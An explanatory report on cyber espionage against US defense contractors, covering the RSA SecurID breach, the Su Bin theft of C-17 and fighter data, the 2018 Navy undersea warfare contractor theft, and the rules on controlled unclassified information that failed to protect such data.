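RSA's parent company, EMC (2011), filed the March 17 announcement with US regulators. Coviello wrote that the attackers had extracted "certain information" related to SecurID. He was confident that the information did not allow a "successful direct attack" on customers, but said it could be used to weaken their protection as part of a broader attack. An accompanying note urged immediate action and listed nine general measures, such as strong PINs, limited administrator rights and training against suspicious emails, but did not list replacing the tokens.

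Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objected in *RSA Breach Fallout* (2011) that without knowing what the thieves had, customers could not tell whether they needed new tokens, new PINs or better protection for their login servers. Bobby Kuzma, who ran a company that sold security products, said in eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack* (2011) that RSA "clearly knew" what the intruders had stolen and should have replaced the tokens at once.

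RSA could reasonably defend the speed of its response. Coviello told Congress that the company had caught the attack in progress and disclosed it quickly, while in 86 percent of the breaches in a Verizon study, the victim had learned of the breach from someone else. RSA also contacted thousands of customers. It refused to give details, arguing that they would put customers in more danger. That argument is weaker, because the thieves already had the files. At most, they might have learned from the details which files were worth using.

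If Curry and Castignola remember correctly, Kuzma was probably wrong that RSA knew what it had lost. But their account makes the letter's wording harder to defend. Curry recalled thinking that the company would go out of business, and that governments and banks could no longer be sure who was connecting to their networks. RSA could have told customers that it did not know whether the seeds were safe, and advised them to plan as if the seeds were compromised. Coviello's sentence about direct attacks was accurate, since a thief still needed a PIN, but it made the theft sound less serious than RSA's managers thought it was.

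A franker letter might not have protected Lockheed Martin. Coviello wrote in June that RSA had worked with defense companies, which he did not name, to replace their tokens on a faster schedule, so some of them evidently got more help than the public did. If the Computerworld report is right, Northrop Grumman replaced its tokens without waiting for details. Lockheed Martin still had 45,000 to replace two months after the breach, and it has not explained why. The letter's vagueness probably did the most harm to customers who had no private contact with RSA and no security staff able to guess what "certain information" meant.

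RSA offered replacement tokens more widely on June 6, at first mainly to companies that used them to protect corporate networks and intellectual property. Coviello then told the Wall Street Journal that the offer covered "virtually every customer". An analyst at the research firm Gartner estimated the cost of replacing them at $1.30 per token, or about $52 million for all 40 million tokens.

Customers got new seeds with their new tokens, but they still had to trust a supplier whose network they could not inspect. Kuzma was moving his customers to a smaller competitor whose product gave them more control over how the codes were generated.

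## What do the court records of the Su Bin case show?

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who sold aircraft equipment, pleaded guilty in March 2016 to conspiring with two men in China to hack American defense contractors. The group stole technical files on Boeing's C-17 military transport plane and on the F-22 and F-35 fighters. The FBI obtained emails in which the thieves discussed what to take and what it was worth, whereas after the RSA theft outsiders could only guess which files the intruders had copied.

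The court papers are not equally reliable. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, Su accepted a statement of facts that both sides promised not to contest. The department's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) is the prosecutors' argument for a longer sentence, supported by sworn statements from two engineers and an FBI agent. The criminal complaint of June 2014 quotes reports in which the hackers described their own success, so its largest numbers are unconfirmed claims.

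### How the three men divided the work

Since 2003 Su had owned Beijing Lode Technology, which supplied equipment for cable harnesses, the bundles of wiring that run through an aircraft. Carr (2014) writes in *Su Bin, Lode-Tech, And Privatizing Cyber Espionage In The PRC* that the company distributed products for a Kansas City firm, which advertised that its equipment was used on the Patriot missile. Su's company had also shared space with Boeing at a Beijing trade show. Kidwell writes in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, a history by the US Air Force's investigative service, that the company was a small player with a handful of employees, but that Su made close contacts across the defense industry.

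Prosecutors did not name the two men in China and called them UC1 and UC2, for unindicted co-conspirators. The plea agreement describes the following routine:

1. Su emailed UC1 the people, companies and technologies to target.
2. UC1 broke into a company's computers and sent Su directory listings, which show the names of files and folders but not their contents.
3. Su marked the items worth stealing.
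4. UC1 went back and copied them, using techniques to avoid detection.
5. Su translated some of the stolen documents into Chinese, and all three men wrote reports explaining why the material was valuable.

On December 14, 2009, for example, Su sent UC1 an email titled "Target" with a file of US executives' names and positions. Three days later he sent email addresses and four names connected with a European company. Lists like these would help a hacker write convincing spear-phishing messages, though the plea agreement does not explain how UC1 used them. The agreement attributes the break-ins to UC1 alone. UC2 received copies of some emails and worked on the reports.

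Su's lawyers asked for a lighter sentence, arguing that he had played a minor role and that the other two could have managed without him. Prosecutors replied that without Su, UC1 would not have known "whom to target, what to steal, or how to explain its significance." This probably overstates his role. Carr's summary of the complaint lists other operations that UC1 reported to UC2, including the theft of 20 gigabytes from a US military contractor and control of the website of a Russian-Indian missile program. Prosecutors say Su helped with several of the projects in the hackers' reports, but they do not say he chose all of them. His contribution is much clearer in the theft of the C-17 files.

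### Choosing files on the C-17

On January 21, 2010, UC1 sent Su an archive called "C-17 2" and asked what the files were and which were important. The archive contained at least four directory listings from various servers, one about 321 pages long and another about 1,381.

Within days, Su sent back a 1,467-page Word document with 146 files or folders highlighted in yellow, and told UC1 that these were the useful ones. If each page held 45 lines, the document listed about 66,000 items and Su picked roughly one in 450. The share of the data he wanted could have been much larger, because a single highlighted folder might hold thousands of files.

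At least 19 of the highlighted files had "test" or "testing" in their names, such as "Compatibility Test Report" and "C-17 LOAD TESTING". Unlike a drawing of a part, a test report can show whether the part works and under what load it fails. Without the report, an engineer copying the part would have to run those tests again. Su had the training to recognize the value of such a report from its file name, but UC1 apparently did not.

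Selecting files first also saved UC1 from downloading and examining material nobody wanted. It probably lowered the risk of discovery too, since smaller transfers are harder to notice.

By February 2, Su had received 13 emails from UC1 with eight file listings related to the C-17. That day he sent UC1 a document with prices for categories of C-17 data. His lawyers later claimed he had based the prices only on lists of file names. Prosecutors pointed out that in the same document, Su said he had shown stolen files to experts in China, who had never seen anything like them. He must therefore have had at least some of the files' contents by then.

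A Boeing engineer told the FBI in 2013 that the company kept the C-17's part files in one database and the plans showing how the parts connect in another, according to an FBI affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit C to Defendant's Motion for Bail Pending Appeal* (2017). The part files showed how to build each part but not where it went, so even a complete set would not have shown how to assemble the aircraft. Su admitted that the Boeing servers held the detailed files needed to make the C-17's components, but he did not admit to taking the assembly plans, and the plea agreement does not mention them.

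### The F-35 test plan and the F-22 missile launcher

Prosecutors chose two other documents to prove that Su had stolen trade secrets, and had the engineers who wrote them explain their value. John Korstian, who had worked on the F-35 at Lockheed Martin, was responsible for the jet's flight test plan. Lockheed Martin's staff spent about 59,959 hours on the plan, roughly 30 years of work for one full-time employee. In March 2012, Su edited a version with sections in English and Chinese, and he emailed it to UC1 that May.

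The plan sets out how many test aircraft to build, how many flights and ground tests to run, what instruments to use and how long each phase should last. It also lists every planned component test and describes how to send, store and process the data. Korstian testified that these choices reflect decisions about cost, timing and staff that the government weighs when it awards contracts, so a competing company could learn how Lockheed Martin prepares a bid. A country developing its own stealth fighter could use the plan as a checklist. It would learn less about how well the F-35 flies, because Lockheed Martin finished the plan while still designing the aircraft, and Korstian lists no test results among its contents.

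Korstian found that the copy Su sent had the same English text as the original but different formatting, team logo and export certification number. It also had pictures of a Boeing 737 that Lockheed Martin had converted to test the F-35's electronics in flight. Neither that aircraft nor the pictures existed in August 2001, when the company completed the original. The thieves may have stolen a later edition or added pictures from elsewhere, but Korstian did not say which. The difference matters because a rival would have learned more from a later edition about how the program had developed.

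The F-22 document was a training presentation of more than 140 pages on a missile launcher. Nicolas DeSimini wrote it for a class in March 2004 with a small team at EDO, which made the launcher. The F-22 carries its missiles inside the fuselage because weapons under the wings would make the aircraft easier for radar to detect. The launcher has to push a missile out of the aircraft before the missile can fly off.

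DeSimini said the presentation contained photographs, three-dimensional drawings, hydraulic and electrical diagrams, some performance figures and instructions for installing and removing the launcher. He thought a reader could reverse-engineer much of the work behind the launcher. That could spare a rival some of the hardest design work on an internal weapons bay, though it would reveal little about the rest of the F-22.

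DeSimini's assessment covers all 140 pages of the presentation, but the FBI showed him only five images of it. UC1 had photographed the presentation on a computer screen and emailed the pictures to Su on April 4, 2010. UC1 presumably had the whole file, since he could display it.

For the sentencing rule on trade secrets, prosecutors had to show that the information was secret, that its owner had taken reasonable steps to protect it and that secrecy gave it economic value. They did not have to show that either document would help build a weapon. They cited the case of Dongfan Chung, the former Boeing engineer, in which the appeals court held that documents can be trade secrets partly because they reveal how a contractor solves problems. The two engineers therefore concentrated on competitors, and neither was asked to estimate the military damage.

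### 85,000 files or 630,000?

Both totals for stolen C-17 files come from the hackers. The Register (2014) reported that they claimed to have taken 630,000 files, amounting to 65 gigabytes. Prosecutors, citing a different document, wrote in 2016 that UC1 had claimed 85,000. They did not explain the difference. Kidwell repeats the larger number as fact, without mentioning where it came from.

In the FBI affidavit, the Boeing engineer said that the C-17 had about 112,910 unique parts, each with about six associated documents. That makes roughly 677,460 documents, so 630,000 would be about 93 percent of the collection and 85,000 about 13 percent. A plausible explanation for the gap is that the hackers counted everything they could see for the larger total and only what they had copied for the smaller. The two totals might also come from different dates, or from counts that treated folders and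 duplicates differently.

The 65 gigabytes of stolen data could fit either file count. The average file would be about 103 kilobytes if there were 630,000 files and about 765 kilobytes if there were 85,000, and both sizes are possible for a mixture of drawings and text, particularly after compression. Some of the 65 gigabytes may not concern the C-17. *Chinese Executive charged of hacking on Boeing and other defense contractors* (Paganini, 2014) describes them as data that the hackers took over a couple of years, including information on the C-17.

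The smaller figure, 85,000, is safer to use than 630,000. Prosecutors chose it even though the larger one would have better supported their point that the seven manuals they had priced were a tiny fraction of the theft. But 85,000 is still only a claim, because prosecutors did not present a count by Boeing or the FBI.

Readers have good reason to doubt the hackers' descriptions of their work. According to Paganini, the hackers reported that Boeing's internal network had 18 domains and 10,000 computers, and that they had found the C-17 files in a "secret network" after "painstaking labor and slow groping". An FBI agent confirmed that data had left Boeing's systems, but he had no evidence that any of it was classified. He also warned that the hackers could have exaggerated their success.

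### Money and intended recipients

Some of the reports were requests for money. In November 2011 Su edited one about a weapons program that prosecutors called Project A to keep its identity secret. The report described the information a foreign organization had already acquired, explained its value and asked for support to get more. Su wrote that the material had "extremely vital significance" for speeding up China's own version. Because they were asking for money, he and his partners had a reason to make the stolen files sound important.

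The same report is the best evidence of who was supposed to receive them. Su emailed three versions to the other two men. The second and third referred to 2PLA, the Second Department of the PLA's General Staff, which handled military intelligence. They also mentioned an organization called QTC. The defense said QTC meant Qingan Group, a company. It also argued that Su had opened the report rather than written it, because the file's metadata recorded an editing time of one second.

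Prosecutors had the stronger argument. The FBI agent showed that saving a Word document under a new name resets its recorded editing time, and each version of the report had a new name. Su had also admitted in his plea agreement that he edited the report. Because the report referred to QTC as "your department" when addressing 2PLA, prosecutors argued that QTC answered to the military whatever its formal name. This evidence makes it likely that Su meant the report for military intelligence, but it does not prove that 2PLA ordered the thefts or paid for them.

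Descriptions of the two hackers also changed between 2014 and 2016. In 2014, Carr read the complaint as describing hackers for hire, and an unsigned news report, *Chinese man accused of hacking into US computers* (2014), said that Su had tried to sell some of the data to state-owned companies. By 2016, prosecutors called both hackers military officers. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the sentence, *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Computer Systems*, cites a senior department official as saying they were in the PLA Air Force. The plea agreement identifies them only as Chinese citizens living in China, and the sentencing response does not give their names, ranks or unit.

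These accounts are compatible, because officers can both sell information for private gain and pass it to their superiors. Su admitted he had hoped to profit, but maintained that he never earned anything from the scheme. This mix of motives makes it hard to tell which thefts the military wanted and which the three men thought they could sell.

The hackers' reported budgets were small compared with the cost of the aircraft. Weaver (2014) reported in *Chinese hacker nailed in theft from Boeing* that the year-long C-17 operation cost 2.7 million yuan, or roughly $400,000, according to an email between the hackers. Boeing, its predecessor and their subcontractors had spent billions of dollars developing and producing the plane. Paganini reported a separate sum of about $1 million for building a team and infrastructure outside China, but investigators had not established who provided it.

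The hackers presumably spent part of the money on hiding their tracks. They claimed to have sent data through at least three countries, including one unfriendly to the United States. According to Carr's summary, they also used computers in South Korea and Singapore, kept equipment in Hong Kong and Macao, and had people carry the stolen data into mainland China by hand. Carrying it by hand would have left no record of a transfer from an American contractor to a Chinese address.

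### What were the stolen manuals worth?

Under US sentencing guidelines, a larger financial loss leads to a longer recommended prison term. Prosecutors calculated the loss from just seven of the stolen C-17 files. The seven were technical orders, the manuals that tell Air Force crews how to operate and maintain an aircraft. The State Department had confirmed that one of them, a flight manual supplement on the mission computer, contained export-controlled data.

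Colonel Amanda Myers, who ran the Air Force's C-17 program, estimated the cost of writing the manuals. She multiplied the average hours needed for a page by $200, an hourly rate based on Boeing's 2010 contract, and used different costs for text and illustrations. Her estimate for the 2016 editions was $1,875,020. The Air Force no longer knew how many pages of the 2010 editions had been illustrated, so she calculated the lowest possible cost for that year by treating every page as text. That cost was $1,527,200, which was $27,200 above the threshold for the increase that prosecutors wanted.

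The defense's expert, Timothy Sestak, put the cost at $742,177.50. He argued that engineers copy much of a manual from earlier aircraft, that information on the C-17's systems is easy to find online, and that writing gets cheaper as a program matures. But he had not examined the seven manuals and had never worked on the C-17, and prosecutors complained that they could not reproduce his calculations. They also answered his point about maturity by pointing out that Myers had used hours and rates from late in the program, when the staff were experienced, so her model left out the more expensive early work.

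Myers's estimate is more credible and suited a sentencing hearing, but it covers a very small part of the theft. If Lockheed Martin's engineers had also cost $200 an hour, the F-35 flight test plan alone would have cost almost $12 million, more than six times her higher figure. In the plea agreement, prosecutors had promised not to argue for a loss above $2 million. They also set aside another model that valued the same seven manuals at over $3 million. Kidwell explains that investigators had to choose data whose value they could state clearly.

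The military harm from losing a manual depends on what a foreign military could do with its contents, not on what the manual cost to write. The Air Force still had its copies and did not have to pay to have them rewritten. A page that took an hour to write could expose a weakness in the mission computer, while an expensive chapter on routine maintenance might be useless to anyone without a C-17. The court did not need to answer the separate question of whether Chinese aircraft designers gained from the files.

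On July 13, 2016, Judge Christina Snyder sentenced Su to 46 months in prison and fined him $10,000. Prosecutors had asked for 57 months and a $100,000 fine, and the defense had asked for 30 months. The press release does not report which loss figure she accepted.

The federal sentencing guidelines assign each offense a number of levels, and more levels mean a longer recommended sentence. Prosecutors counted 28 for the hacking: a base of 6, plus 2 for sophisticated methods, 16 for the loss and 4 for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. They counted 26 for the illegal export of military data. The higher number applies, and Su's guilty plea reduced it by three to 25, which carries a recommended minimum of 57 months.

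If Snyder accepted Sestak's figure, or rejected the increase for helping a foreign government, the total for hacking would have dropped to 26 or lower. The final level would then have been 23, with a minimum of exactly 46 months. She may have ruled against the prosecutors on at least one of the disputed points. Because the guidelines are advisory, she could also have accepted their calculation and decided that a shorter term was fair.

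### Which companies lost the files?

The plea agreement names only Boeing as a victim. Prosecutors acknowledged in a footnote that they did not know which company's computers some of the files had come from, because many firms had worked on the same projects. It is similarly unclear whose computers the Mars orbiter papers in the Titan Rain case came from.

The F-22 presentation shows how easily an outsider can guess wrong about where stolen files came from. Carr inferred from the wording of a confidentiality marking in the complaint that the F-22 data had come from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker. But the images that the FBI later showed DeSimini were marked as belonging to EDO, a much less prominent company. The marking identifies only the owner, and UC1 could have found the presentation on the network of any company that had received a copy. The source of the F-35 plan is also unclear,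 because Lockheed Martin shared information on the aircraft with partner companies under confidentiality agreements. According to Paganini, the complaint did not explain how the hackers had obtained data on either fighter.

It is also unclear how UC1 first got into Boeing. Employees told the FBI that the company had always required two-factor authentication for remote access, so a stolen password should not have been enough. The engineer who described the C-17 database said an outside subcontractor maintained most of the hardware and had complete access to the files on it, which would have made that subcontractor an attractive target. The plea agreement does not mention entry with a stolen password or through the subcontractor.

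In June 2013, more than three years after Su highlighted the C-17 listing, the FBI was investigating whether an employee had helped move C-17 data to China. The agent wrote in the affidavit that hackers sometimes break in entirely from outside and sometimes have an insider who guides them or gives them access. Su's admissions describe only the outside break-in and do not identify anyone at Boeing who helped.

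## What was stolen from the Navy's undersea warfare contractor in 2018?

In January and February 2018, hackers copied 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Newport, Rhode Island, which does research and development on submarines and underwater weapons. The files included plans for a secret anti-ship missile project called Sea Dragon. Nearly everything known about the theft comes from unnamed American officials quoted in The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*, published that June. The officials blamed China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). There seems to be no public court record of this theft, unlike the Su Bin case, in which a guilty plea and sworn statements let outsiders check parts of the story.

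The reported total is more than nine times the 65 gigabytes that the hackers in the Su Bin case claimed to have taken. Size is a poor guide to value, because sensor recordings can take up far more space than drawings or manuals. It is also slightly unclear what the figure covers. The Washington Post wrote that the hackers took 614 gigabytes on Sea Dragon "as well as" three other kinds of data, which might mean that the 614 gigabytes did not include the other data. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Government Hackers Steal Trove of U.S. Navy Data* and the Council on Foreign Relations' database entry *Compromise of a U.S. Navy contractor* (2018) both treat 614 gigabytes as the total.

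### The Sea Dragon missile

Sea Dragon belonged to the Strategic Capabilities Office, which the Pentagon set up in 2012 to find new uses for existing military technology. The Pentagon had publicly said only that the project would combine an existing weapon with an existing Navy platform to create a "disruptive offensive capability". Officials told the Washington Post that the aim was to put a supersonic anti-ship missile on submarines by 2020.

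A faster missile leaves a ship's crew less time to react. A missile detected 30 kilometers away arrives in a little under two minutes at 270 meters per second, a typical subsonic speed, and in 30 seconds at 1,000 meters per second, about three times the speed of sound. Sea Dragon's speed is not public.

The Washington Post withheld certain details about the missile at the request of the Navy, which argued that releasing them could harm national security. The article does not give the missile's range or guidance system, or explain how complete the stolen plans were.

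The War Zone's *What Secretive Anti-Ship Missile Did China Hack From The U.S. Navy?* traces the project's progress through budget documents. Work began in fiscal year 2015. The next year, the developers designed equipment for underwater tests and successfully tested the weapon on land. They expected to start underwater tests by the end of September 2018. The Pentagon asked for nearly $150 million for 2019, less than half of its request for 2018. The 2018 request alone would then be roughly $300 million, which is hard to reconcile with the Post's figure of "more than $300 million" since late 2015. The hackers took the files before the planned underwater tests, so the files may describe a missile that engineers later changed.

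The War Zone also tried to identify the missile, since the United States had no supersonic anti-ship cruise missile in service. Its candidates included a submarine-launched version of the SM-6, a Navy air-defense missile that can also hit ships, and two supersonic cruise missile designs that the military had apparently dropped. It argued that the other stolen data suggested the missile was the SM-6, which relies on outside sensors and communications to find its target. This is weak evidence, because the contractor could have held that data for unrelated work.

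The same article predicted that China would try to copy the missile instead of devising a defense against it. China could do both, and a defense might need much less information than a copy. A navy that knows a missile's speed and how it finds its target can adjust its radars and decoys without being able to build the missile.

### Sensors, codes and signals

The other three kinds of data concern how submarines detect enemies, communicate and stay hidden. Bryan Clark, a naval analyst, told the Washington Post that the United States would rely heavily on submarines early in a war with China, because China had little ability to hunt them.

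The signals and sensor data could help China judge how far away American forces can detect its submarines, according to James Stavridis, a retired admiral. For example, if the data showed that a sensor picks up a Chinese submarine at 20 kilometers when it moves fast but at only 5 kilometers when it moves slowly, a Chinese captain would know when to slow down and how close he could safely get.

The radio-room data related to cryptographic systems, which encrypt a submarine's messages. John Schindler, a former National Security Agency analyst, compared the loss to the Allies' breaking of Germany's Enigma cipher, which helped them destroy German submarines in the Second World War. Fortune's *Chinese Hackers Steal Sensitive Data on U.S. Subs and Missiles* relayed the comparison but noted that the Germans did not know the Allies were reading their messages, whereas the United States could respond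 to the theft by changing its codes. Designers of modern ciphers also try to keep messages safe even if an enemy knows how the equipment works, as long as the keys stay secret. The officials did not say that the hackers had taken any keys.

An electronic warfare library is a catalog of the signals that radars and other equipment give off. A submarine's crew can compare a signal with the library to identify a nearby ship or aircraft. Stavridis said the stolen library could show China how much the United States knew about Chinese radars, and perhaps about the sounds Chinese vessels make. China could then alter the signals that the Americans recognize. The loss of the library may be harder to repair than the loss of the cryptographic data, because the Navy would have to collect the new signals before it could identify them.

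All of this was on the contractor's unclassified network. The officials said the material would count as classified when combined, an effect called aggregation. This implies that the separate files were not secret, which is surprising for an electronic warfare library. The War Zone ranks such libraries among the most sensitive data the Pentagon gathers. The contractor may have held only extracts or equipment manuals, or someone may have stored secret files on the wrong network. The officials' short descriptions fit either possibility.

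Stavridis said the theft would be "a significant reversal for the United States" if the hackers had broken into one of the tightly restricted systems that protect the most advanced weapons. They broke into a contractor's unclassified network, so this condition was probably not met, even if the network held some of the same information.

### What did the Navy confirm?

The Navy confirmed very little. Its spokesman, Cmdr. Bill Speaks, told the Washington Post that companies must notify the government of cyber incidents on networks that contain controlled unclassified information (CUI). He would not discuss details and described only what the Navy would do "if such an intrusion were to occur". He also would not confirm the Post's account to the news agency AFP, whose story SecurityWeek carried.

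Defense News took Speaks to mean that the contractor had notified the Navy, but he had only described the rule. The Navy gave Reuters much the same wording, which DW quoted. The Navy's request to withhold details suggests that the missile project was real and sensitive, but it does not confirm what the hackers took.

The figure of 614 gigabytes, the list of four kinds of material and the attribution to China therefore all come from unnamed officials. The officials also said that the Navy was leading the investigation with the FBI's help, and that the Pentagon's Damage Assessment Management Office had already assessed the damage. That assessment is not public.

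The Navy came closest to acknowledging the theft in March 2019, when Navy Secretary Spencer released a study he had ordered the previous October. *Secretary of the Navy Releases Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (Spencer, 2019), the announcement of the study, mentioned "the loss of significant amounts" of Navy data, but no particular contractor or theft.

The contractor's name is still not public. A forum post by seruriermarshal, *Sea Dragon anti-ship missile*, quoted a USNI News report that General Dynamics Electric Boat, a submarine builder, was developing the missile. This doesn't prove that Electric Boat was the victim, since many companies can hold files on one weapon.

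### The MSS in Guangdong

Investigators told the Washington Post that the hackers worked for a division of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) in Guangdong province. Peter Mattis, a former CIA analyst, said MSS hackers were more skilled than those of the People's Liberation Army and much better at hiding their tracks. If he is right, identifying the provincial division responsible would take unusually good evidence, and the article does not describe any. No published evidence connects this case to Titan Rain, whose intruders Shawn Carpenter traced to routers in Guangdong in 2004.

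In 2020, US prosecutors charged two hackers with ties to the same provincial office. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi stole terabytes of data over more than ten years, partly for the MSS and partly for their own profit. Their targets included the defense industry, and they usually got in through publicly known flaws in web software. They then packed stolen files into encrypted archives, some of which they renamed to look like pictures. The charges make it more plausible that the Guangdong office could have carried out the Navy theft, but the announcement does not mention a Navy contractor or submarine data.

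Another group wanted undersea research. In March 2019 iDefense, a security research unit of the consulting firm Accenture, reported that Chinese hackers had targeted at least 27 universities in the United States, Canada and Southeast Asia, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Saving Seafood (2019). The hackers sent spear-phishing emails that appeared to come from partner universities, according to ITPro's *Chinese hackers target maritime military secrets and blitz other global companies*. WBUR's *Woods Hole, MIT Targeted By Chinese Hackers* (2019) named Sea Dragon as one technology they were after. Almost all the universities had worked with the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, which said it had seen no evidence of a breach.

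iDefense's name for this group was Mudcarp, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Scope of MUDCARP Attacks Highlight Third-Party Risk* reported. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* lists Mudcarp among the names for a group run from Hainan, a different province. In 2021 prosecutors accused three MSS officers there and a hacker at their front company of taking part in thefts from 2011 to 2018, including technology for submersibles and autonomous vehicles. If these identifications are right, at least two provincial MSS offices were looking for undersea technology. They may have been duplicating each other's work, since prosecutors in the i-Soon case alleged that some MSS bureaus operated independently. The Hainan charges do not explain who broke into the Navy contractor.

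### Stricter contract terms

On September 28, 2018, James Geurts, the Navy's head of acquisition, ordered stronger security for contracts that posed enough risk to a critical program or technology. *DOD Contractor Cybersecurity*, an analysis by the law firm Miles & Stockbridge, describes his memo as a response to high-profile hacks of contractors' unclassified networks. The undersea warfare theft fits that description, though the firm does not name it as the cause.

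Defense contractors already had to protect sensitive data under a standard contract clause. Geurts's memo added government checks and required some protections sooner, according to Crowell & Moring's *Navy Makes Waves By Increasing Cybersecurity Requirements for Select Defense Industrial Base* (2018). Affected companies had to submit full security plans for the government to evaluate, and they had to introduce multifactor authentication immediately. Inside Government Contracts reported that the Navy added the terms to its acquisition rules almost a year after the memo, with standard wording for new contracts.

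The Navy also changed how it reports intrusions internally. The U.S. Navy's *Defense Industrial Base Incident Reporting Requirements* extended the service's special-incident reporting procedures to cover attacks on contractors' networks that contain CUI. The first such report went out on February 22, 2019, about a year after the undersea warfare theft.

The Secretary of Defense separately announced an audit of contractors' security, according to The National Law Review. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that 126 contractors had reported 248 incidents from March 2015 through June 2018. Its auditors checked security at only ten companies. Nine of them came from a sample that was drawn from more than 12,000 contractors but not designed to represent them.

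### The 2019 Cybersecurity Readiness Review

Spencer's study, *Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019), went further than the contract changes and criticized how the Navy was run. It drew on 85 interviews and 31 site visits. Rear Adm. Danelle Barrett, who directed the Navy's cybersecurity division, said it took a more strategic view than earlier efforts (C4ISRNET, *Here's what's different about the Navy's new cybersecurity review*, 2019). The review was explicitly not an investigation of specific thefts, so it does not explain how the undersea warfare contractor lost its data.

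A company has 72 hours to report an incident, but Bayer and colleagues found that many were slow to do so, partly because they feared embarrassment. The company then has to send its computer logs to the Defense Cyber Crime Center, which was short of staff. Analysis could take months or even years, and the office that assesses the damage had to wait for it. In the undersea warfare case, officials said that office had made its assessment within about four months, so either the case got priority or the assessment was preliminary.

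The reviewers concluded that relying on companies to report their own breaches had "demonstrably failed". They also blamed the Navy, saying it did not treat contractors as partners or warn them adequately. In their view, companies would defend themselves better if they knew more about the threat, because they want to protect their own designs. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that companies delay reports and do not always cooperate with investigators. A company that wants to keep its designs secret may not want to admit that it has lost them.

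Bayer and colleagues wrote that the industry "continues to hemorrhage critical data" and that the Navy had not enforced the deadlines in Geurts's memo, added audits, or obtained permission for its investigators to scan contractors' networks. Their criticism of the Navy is specific, although the memo was only five months old when they finished. They offered less support for some of their broader claims. For example, they said a published estimate that economic espionage costs the United States $400 billion a year was a fraction of the true figure, but they gave no calculation.

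Their main recommendation was to put one full-time official in charge of information security policy, reporting directly to the Navy Secretary. The Navy's second-ranking civilian then held that job along with two others. They also wanted individuals held accountable for meeting security standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Navy Identifies Defense Industrial Base Cyber Shortcomings in New Report* (2019). Spencer welcomed the findings and promised to ask Congress for resources.

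### What became of Sea Dragon?

There seems to be no public account of whether Sea Dragon reached submarines by 2020, or at all. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Requests Major Strike Weapons Package in Budget Request* (2026) describes two weapons as new to the Navy's inventory, but neither closely matches how officials described Sea Dragon to the Post. One is a small missile for fighter jets. The other, Conventional Prompt Strike, is a hypersonic missile that destroyers will carry long before submarines do. In 2018, The War Zone thought Sea Dragon was unlikely to be a hypersonic weapon because the project was supposed to adapt an existing weapon. The Pentagon may have canceled the project, renamed it or continued it in secret, and any of these could have happened without the theft.

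## Why is so much valuable weapons data unclassified, and why did the rules not protect it?

Much valuable weapons data is unclassified because thousands of companies need it to build and repair weapons, and few of them could do that work on classified networks. Since about 2016 the US government has required contractors to protect the more sensitive part of this data, but it has mostly let them judge for themselves whether they comply. A plan to send outside assessors into many more companies was due to take effect in November 2026, but the Department of Defense suspended it in July 2026.

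### Sensitive but not secret

GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) defines controlled unclassified information (CUI) as information that the government holds, or that a company creates or holds for it, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* lists technical drawings and specifications as examples. The definition excludes information on a company's own systems that neither came from the government nor was made for it. A firm that develops a sensor with its own money could therefore hold drawings that a foreign military would want but the CUI rules do not cover.

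Export-controlled technical data, which may not leave the United States without a license, can also be controlled unclassified information (CUI). Export law restricts who may receive a document, while the CUI rules govern how a company stores and shares it. Export law can punish an engineer who emails a drawing abroad, but it does not make the company's network harder to break into. Hackers in the earlier cases took a C-17 flight manual supplement, the F-35 flight test plan and schematics of NASA's Mars orbiter, all of which contained export-controlled data or carried an export marking.

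### Why the data stays on ordinary networks

About three-quarters of the Defense Department's roughly 200,000 suppliers are small businesses, according to GAO. If the government classified every drawing, each company that needed one would have to get its staff cleared and work on a separate network.

MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports testimony that Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, gave to a House subcommittee in November 2026. Her company sends parts to subcontractors for specialized work such as heat treatment, and those firms need technical information to do it. She said she is often told to share only what each firm needs, but that nobody can neatly separate or redact an engineering drawing without removing critical manufacturing details. Some firms also need printed copies next to their machines.

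The government makes controlled unclassified information (CUI) harder to protect by marking it inconsistently. If only a few pages in a package need protection but the marking does not identify them, a company may have to secure the whole package and every system that handles it. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) quotes a post from the department's own technology office that calls marking "a primary operational challenge" for the supply chain.

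### How harmless documents can reveal a secret

An invented missile shows how aggregation, the effect that officials described in the 2018 undersea warfare theft, can make harmless documents reveal a secret. Suppose the missile takes off from the ground and its speed and range are classified. Five unclassified documents each give one figure that somebody needs for routine work:

| Document | Who needs it | What it states |
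|---|---|---|
| Transport manual | Crane and truck crews | The loaded missile weighs 1,000 kilograms |
| Fire-safety sheet | Storage depot | It contains 400 kilograms of propellant |
| Test-stand drawing | Builders of the stand | The motor pushes with 50,000 newtons |
| Camera order | Staff filming a motor test | The motor burns for 20 seconds |
| Battery specification | Battery maker | The steering has power for 90 seconds |

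Multiplying the third and fourth figures gives the motor's total push, 50,000 × 20 = 1,000,000 newton-seconds. Dividing that by the 400 kilograms of propellant gives an exhaust speed of 2,500 meters per second.

The standard rocket equation then gives the missile's speed as the exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of the ratio of full to empty weight. Here that is 2,500 × ln(1,000/600), or about 1,277 meters per second, nearly four times the speed of sound. Air resistance and gravity would slow a real missile, so this is an upper limit.

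The battery specification shows that the missile can steer for only 90 seconds. At a maximum speed of 1,277 meters per second, it can fly at most about 115 kilometers in that time, so it is unlikely to hit a moving ship farther away.

An official who reviewed the five documents one at a time would see no reason to classify any of them. The battery maker has only one of them and could not do the calculation, but a prime contractor might keep all five on one server.

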